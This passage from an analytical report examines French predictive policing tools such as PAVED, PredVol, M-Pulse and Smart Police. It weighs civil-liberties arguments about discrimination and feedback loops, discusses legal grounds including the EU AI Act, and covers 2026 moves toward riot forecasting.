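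The sources disagree about what happened to PAVED. La Quadrature du Net writes that the gendarmerie put the project on hold in 2019, shortly before a planned national launch, and that Colonel Perrot spoke of a possible "reuse". But in September 2019, Léchenet reported that the software, under the name "decisional analysis", was already on all gendarmes' work computers and tablets, and that there were plans to add road safety data. Perhaps the gendarmerie installed it everywhere and then stopped supporting it. If so, it can't have considered the trial a failure at first.

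Gosselin's interviews give the hypothesis some support here too. She wrote in her 2019 report that PAVED seemed to point to areas the gendarmes already watched or knew about. However, slow data updates, which Perrot himself mentioned, could also explain the pause. The gendarmerie has given no reason for it. According to the association's sources, the gendarmerie is still researching forecasting and would probably use it again if the technology proved effective and the circumstances were favourable.

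M-Pulse declined for different reasons. The 2020 lockdowns stopped public events for months, leaving its event map little to forecast, and Marseille's municipal police turned to other work. The model also scored an event by what had happened around similar ones, so it needed records from city departments and the national police. A source in the municipal force told La Quadrature du Net that some departments did not enter their information and that the national police apparently did not send theirs regularly.

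The association writes that the pandemic put a "definitive stop" to the use of M-Pulse, but its own source said only, "We're not using it as much as we should." Under the contract with Engie, the city should have received a report with "quantifiable results" at the end of 2019. The project was already behind schedule before the pandemic, and no such results are known. The city councillor Christophe Hugon gave another reason for the change of course, saying that most of the uses the previous council had planned were illegal and unrealistic.

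## The discrimination argument and the call for a ban

La Quadrature du Net considers discrimination the most serious problem with predictive policing tools, and argues that it would remain a problem even if the tools worked. A forecast that fails to reduce crime can still change where police go and whom they stop. The evidence for some of the group's claims about discrimination is much better than for others.

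### Residents' characteristics as inputs

French official statistics don't classify residents by ethnicity, but they cover nationality, immigration background and income, any of which can serve as a proxy for it. PAVED used all three, and PredVol's developers started with more than 600 variables. La Quadrature du Net fears that high unemployment, poverty or a large share of residents born outside the European Union may raise a neighbourhood's score.

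In a hypothetical example, two neighbourhoods each had 20 car thefts last year, and the formula adds 0.2 points to that number for every percentage point of residents born abroad. A neighbourhood with 5% born abroad scores 21, and one with 30% scores 26. The second gets more patrols even though both had the same number of thefts. This happens even without a feedback loop or errors in the police records, and the difference lasts because a neighbourhood's make-up changes slowly.

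Outsiders don't know whether PAVED's formula worked this way. A variable can lower a score as well as raise it, and a high average income could easily raise the burglary score, sending patrols to better-off streets. The gendarmerie could show how the formula worked by publishing the 15 variables and their weights. La Quadrature du Net partly blames the obscurity on machine learning, whose results even the designers may be unable to explain. But PAVED had a chart ranking the variables by influence, so secrecy is a bigger obstacle to understanding this tool than complexity.

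The association cites as a precedent the algorithms of France's family-benefits fund, which it also considers discriminatory. Those algorithms score individuals, which none of the six police tools does. No known French study has measured whether using any of the six tools led to more patrols in poor or immigrant neighbourhoods than using a map of past offences would have.

### The feedback loop

Police records can bias a forecast even if the software uses no statistics on residents. Officers see and record more offences where they patrol more. If the software treats those records as a sign of high risk, it recommends more patrols, which leads to still more recorded offences. La Quadrature du Net points out that sociologists have argued since the 1960s that crime statistics tend to reflect police activity.

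The strength of this feedback loop depends on who reports the offences. Suppose districts A and B have 100 offences each, and A starts with 60% of the patrols. Patrols find offences in each district in proportion to its share of the patrols.

| Who reports offences | Where patrols go | Recorded in A | Recorded in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols only | 60% to A, 40% to B | 60 | 40 |
| Patrols only | All to A | 100 | 0 |
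| Victims report 90 in each district, patrols find the rest | 60% to A, 40% to B | 96 | 94 |
| Victims report 90 in each district, patrols find the rest | All to A | 100 | 90 |

If districts A and B have the same number of offences but A gets 60% of the patrols and B gets 40%, A will appear to have more crime when only patrols report offences. If commanders then divide the patrols in proportion to the records, the 60 to 40 split will continue indefinitely. If they send every patrol to the district with the most records, B's offences will no longer be recorded.

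With victims' reports, the records show 96 and 94. A commander who divides the next patrols in that proportion gives A 50.5% of them, and the gap almost closes in one round. More generally, if victims report a fraction *r* of offences, each round multiplies A's excess over half the patrols by

(1 − *r*) / (1 + *r*)

The factor is 1 when *r* is 0, so the excess never shrinks. When *r* is 0.9, the factor is about 0.05, and an excess of 10 percentage points falls to about half a point.

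Sending every patrol to the district with the most recorded offences still favours A. A lead of two records is enough to bring all the patrols to A, which then has 100 recorded offences against 90 and so keeps the patrols. Victims' reports make the records much more accurate, but A's residents see just as many police as they would without those reports.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled the same process as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each neighbourhood. The patrol goes to the neighbourhood whose colour is drawn, and if it discovers an offence there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. They proved that if one of two neighbourhoods has slightly more crime, it eventually gets nearly all the patrols. Offences reported by residents weaken this effect but don't remove it.

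The same happens in the two-district example if A has 110 offences, B has 100, and patrols are divided in proportion to the records. A would end up with every patrol if only patrols reported offences. If victims reported 90%, A would settle at about 52.5% of the patrols, slightly above its 52.4% share of the offences.

Ensign and colleagues also proposed correcting the model by giving less weight to each offence that patrols discover in areas they visit more often. La Quadrature du Net says that, as far as it knows, the designers of the French tools never seriously considered feedback loops.

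The feedback loop was probably weak for the two national tools, because PredVol forecast only car thefts, which victims nearly always report, and PAVED only vehicle thefts and burglaries. Smart Police is more exposed because it covers traffic violations and disturbances that officers notice. Its forecasts also use residents' complaints, and people in some neighbourhoods may simply complain more. The feedback argument is therefore strongest for Smart Police, though no town hall is known to use its forecasts regularly.

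La Quadrature du Net accepts that full proof would need more research. Its only direct French evidence is an interviewee who claims to have seen recorded crime rise in marginalised neighbourhoods because of the feedback loop. But recorded crime would also rise if more crime occurred, or if extra patrols arrived for reasons unrelated to the software. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need the forecasts and records showing whether a victim or a patrol reported each offence.

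### Correlation and "broken windows"

The association accuses developers of confusing correlation with causation, "whether through bad faith or ideological laziness". This is a weak objection to forecasting in general. A barometer helps to forecast rain without causing it, and a neighbourhood's average age could help to forecast burglary in the same way.

Knowing what causes a correlation matters more when someone applies it in a new place. La Quadrature du Net cites Peter Kitchen's 2006 study of the Canadian cities of Ottawa and Saskatoon as evidence that the link between crime and social status varies with geography. If the same is true in France, a formula fitted to national figures could be wrong about particular areas. The gendarmerie could check this by comparing PAVED's errors across the 11 trial departments.

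Causes also matter to whoever reads the results. A commander who saw a nationality statistic near the top of PAVED's chart could easily conclude that foreigners were committing the burglaries, but a correlation can't show that.

The association also objects to the theories of crime behind the tools. It compares Edicia's idea that petty crime leads to serious crime with the "broken windows" theory, which James Wilson and George Kelling published in the United States in 1982. Drawing on a 1969 psychological study, Wilson and Kelling argued that firm action against minor offences would curb serious ones. The association cites the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt to argue that the theory is largely discredited, and adds that it helped to criminalise the poor.

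According to the association, Edicia's module also assumes that crime spreads to nearby places. This assumption is separate from the one about petty crime and more reasonable for burglary, since burglars often return to areas they know. The assumption about petty crime is more troubling in software for municipal police. If minor offences raise the forecast for serious ones, patrols will go wherever earlier patrols recorded minor offences, which brings back the strong form of the feedback loop. It is not known how much weight the module gives to either assumption.

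### Vehicle checks

The most serious allegation comes from a source whom La Quadrature du Net describes as well informed. The source said that, because of PAVED's forecasts, the public prosecutor authorised gendarmes to take up positions in transit areas and stop vehicles nearby. The gendarmes allegedly checked number plates and driving licences, and sometimes searched the vehicles.

The account is plausible. French prosecutors can order checks in writing for a set place and period to look for particular offences, including theft. Officers can then stop drivers without suspecting them individually. A map of likely vehicle thefts would conveniently justify the choice of place. But a map of past thefts could have justified it just as well, so the account, even if true, does not show that forecasting led to more checks.

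The association writes that, "if accurate", the account means that checks took place on the "sole basis" of the technology, but the source is not reported to have said this. In the summary of the English edition, the association drops the condition and writes that the tools "result in police abuses of power". One unnamed source can't support that claim. The prosecutors' written orders would be much better evidence, because anyone with access to PAVED's maps could compare them with the places and dates in the orders.

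Such checks would do some harm even if officers behaved correctly. The association argues that preventive stops create a strong sense of injustice and mistrust, citing *Pulled Over*, a 2014 book on police stops in the United States by Charles Epp, Steven Maynard-Moody and Donald Haider-Markel.

### What developers and police reply

The gendarmerie's description of PAVED as "decision support" is accurate, but it is a strong defence only if commanders knew how the variables affected the scores and when to disregard the scores. Léchenet reported that the gendarmerie gave users no specific instructions, and La Quadrature du Net could not find out what instructions patrols in high-risk areas received. Any correction of the scores may therefore have depended on the individual officer.

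Edicia and other developers say their forecasts process no personal data, and the documents on Smart Police mention procedures for anonymising data. But officers can enter rumours and scan identity cards elsewhere in the software. La Quadrature du Net therefore wants the whole product carefully checked against data protection law, even if the forecasts use no personal data. It knows of no legal analysis by Edicia or its customers of the risk of illegal profiling, and the CNIL has no documents on the product.

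This objection is sound but separate from the complaint about discrimination, which removing names would not resolve. Even fully anonymous statistics can lead police to send more patrols to a neighbourhood because of who lives there.

Supporters of predictive policing have a stronger reply to the feedback argument, which is that patrols are meant to prevent crime and reassure residents rather than to catch more offenders. If patrols deter thieves, recorded thefts fall in the places they visit, and the next forecast should fall too. PAVED used only records of burglaries and vehicle thefts, so a patrol that recorded other offences would not have raised its forecasts.

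Residents would still have had those extra encounters with police. La Quadrature du Net says that a greater police presence will "undoubtedly" lead to more criminalisation and police violence, especially where relations with the police are already bad. The fear is reasonable, but "undoubtedly" is too strong without French figures on stops, fines or complaints in the areas the tools marked as high-risk.

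### What the ban would cover

The association wants France to ban predictive policing and to evaluate its implementation, effects and risks. It expects greater transparency to strengthen the case for a ban. The national forces have shelved their tools, but the association still wants a ban because the forces could revive or replace PAVED. The interior ministry's 2020 white paper proposed spending 1% of GDP on internal security by 2030.

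The scope of the proposed ban is less clear. Statewatch, in its notice of the English edition, ties the demand to the dangers of tools that use socio-demographic data. That reason would cover PAVED, but not Risk Terrain Modeling, which apparently relies on features of the street. La Quadrature du Net's own conclusion applies to predictive policing as a whole, although the association says that M-Pulse does not appear to raise the same concerns as PAVED or Smart Police.

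In the summary, the association also describes predictive policing as "hotspot policing", a term that can include sending patrols to places with many past offences. A ban on "hotspot policing" could cover an ordinary crime map, including the map of past thefts that PredVol became. A workable law would have to specify whether it forbids all crime forecasts, only those that use residents' characteristics, or any map that guides patrols.

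La Quadrature du Net calls for a ban because it doesn't think regulation would be enough. It argues that the tools reinforce discrimination "in their very principle" and that the law has shown a "chronic inability" to restrain police demand for surveillance technology. The unanswered records requests support the second point, since the ministry ignored existing transparency rules. But a ban would also need enforcement, and although inspectors would not have to judge a formula, they would still have to find out which software a force was using.

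The first point is harder to defend, because some of the faults could be fixed by measures narrower than a ban. A law could forbid the use of socio-demographic variables, require a correction for offences that patrols discover, and make publication a condition of use. These rules would not help if the police refused to disclose the model, so the association's experience with the ministry is very important to its case.

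### The legal grounds

French law gives the association some support. A 2016 law on digital matters requires public authorities to publish the main rules of the algorithms behind their individual decisions, with exceptions that include public security. The association also cites Constitutional Council decisions from 2018 and 2020 as the basis for further requirements, such as a right of appeal. The 2020 decision was about Parcoursup, the national platform for university admissions.

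These rules are easier to apply to a rejected university applicant, who has received an individual decision, than to a resident of a high-risk zone. A commander who sends a patrol to a neighbourhood has not obviously made a decision about anyone in it. Stopping a driver is closer to an individual decision, but the police could answer that the officer made it and used the map only as a guide to where to patrol. La Quadrature du Net believes the requirements apply if the use of police powers in these zones counts as an individual decision, but it cites no ruling establishing that it does.

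It also relies on a February 2023 ruling by the German Constitutional Court about police in the state of Hesse, who used software from Palantir, an American data-analysis company. As the association summarises it, the court held that linking separate sets of data can create new information about individuals, and that this interferes with their rights beyond the original collection. Police therefore need a clear and accessible legal basis with safeguards.

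The German ruling doesn't bind French courts and has limited use against PAVED, which scored areas using aggregate figures. It is more relevant to Smart Police if the software combines reports on identifiable people. The judges also left lawmakers free to permit such analysis under stricter rules, so the ruling supports regulation more directly than it supports a ban.

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, already bans systems that assess a person's risk of committing an offence solely from profiling or from the person's traits and characteristics. The ban, which took effect on 2 February 2025, does not cover systems that also use other evidence, such as verifiable facts linking the person to a crime. It also does not cover forecasts about places, so it applies to none of the six French tools. The Act's list of high-risk policing systems, which must meet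 stricter requirements, likewise refers to assessments of people.

A neighbourhood score based on residents' income and nationality does not fit clearly into either category. Amnesty International's definition, quoted in Statewatch's *Technologies émergentes et injustice persistante*, covers scores for groups of people as well as for individuals and places. This gap in the AI Act is one of the better arguments for a French ban, but La Quadrature du Net does not use it in the conclusion of its English edition. The EU ban took effect after the edition's cover date of January 2025 but before the association posted the edition on 6 May.

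### The wider European campaign

In June 2025, Statewatch's *New Technology, Old Injustice* brought together findings from Belgium, France, Germany and Spain. It covers tools that score places or people, AI video surveillance and police databases. In the accompanying statement, *Police racism and criminalisation across Europe increasingly fuelled by digital prediction*, Statewatch called for a ban, saying the systems give authorities a justification for monitoring, searching and arresting people.

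This broadens the campaign but adds no independent evidence about France, because Nano and Tréguer did the French research for it too. Wahl (2025) reports in *Civil Rights Organisations Criticise Predictive Policing Projects* that Statewatch and two Belgian human-rights leagues published an earlier national edition of the Belgian part that April, covering both forecasting projects and plans to digitise the Belgian police.

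### From theft to riots in 2026

In its strategy to 2030, the Police nationale (2026) says that it needs to anticipate risks and modernise its tools. The Assemblée nationale's *Amendement N°907* (2026) to a bill on public order and security would extend an experiment with algorithmic analysis of surveillance video until the end of 2030. The government proposed the amendment, and deputies adopted it in July. Such software is meant to detect events as they happen, so it isn't predictive policing as La Quadrature du Net uses the term.

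Deputies in the Assemblée nationale adopted another government amendment, *Amendement N° 902*, which comes closer to predictive policing. It provides for a three-year experiment in which the national police and the gendarmerie would analyse vehicle movements for signs of theft or organised crime. This analysis could single out a particular car, whereas PAVED marked areas where thieves might strike. The amendment could still change before the bill becomes law.

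Interest in forecasting grew that October, when protests by high-school students merged with a movement against the cost of living. After violence on the weekend of 17 October, President Macron spoke of failures of "anticipation" and intelligence, according to Intelligence Online's *Après le 17 octobre, la Direction nationale du renseignement territorial* (2026). The police intelligence service had forecast a much smaller turnout.

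On 21 October, Blanvillain (2026) reported on the technology site Journal du Geek that French police were testing AI to prevent riots. The headline, *Contre les violences urbaines, la police française expérimente une IA*, describes a trial in progress, but the introduction says that police are "going to" use AI to predict crowd movements, as several other countries do. It is therefore unclear whether the trial had started, and no official confirmation is known. The timing suggests a response to the failed forecast of 17 October, but the police could have planned the trial earlier.

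Riots would be much harder to forecast than car thefts, because large riots are rare and each has its own trigger, while a theft model can be trained on thousands of past cases. Developers might turn to social media to make up for this, as Marseille once hoped to do with tweets about "dangerous gatherings". The system would then probably process personal data, including people's political opinions. In that case, the German court's reasoning would apply much better than it does to PAVED, and a mistaken forecast could lead to restrictions on the right to demonstrate.

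Police already have other ways to monitor protesters. Mushro (2026), in *France's Protests Reveal Europe's Expanding Surveillance of Dissent*, lists spyware on organisers' phones and cameras that scan crowds for possible "violent events". On the day Blanvillain's article appeared, La Quadrature du Net published its own criticism of the response to the protests, *Censure et surveillance partout, justice nulle part* (2026). Its opening sections cover pressure on social networks and police use of video, not forecasting. The association believes image analysis is probably the technology police rely on most, and cites the news outlet Disclose's figure of up to a million uses of facial recognition in 2024.
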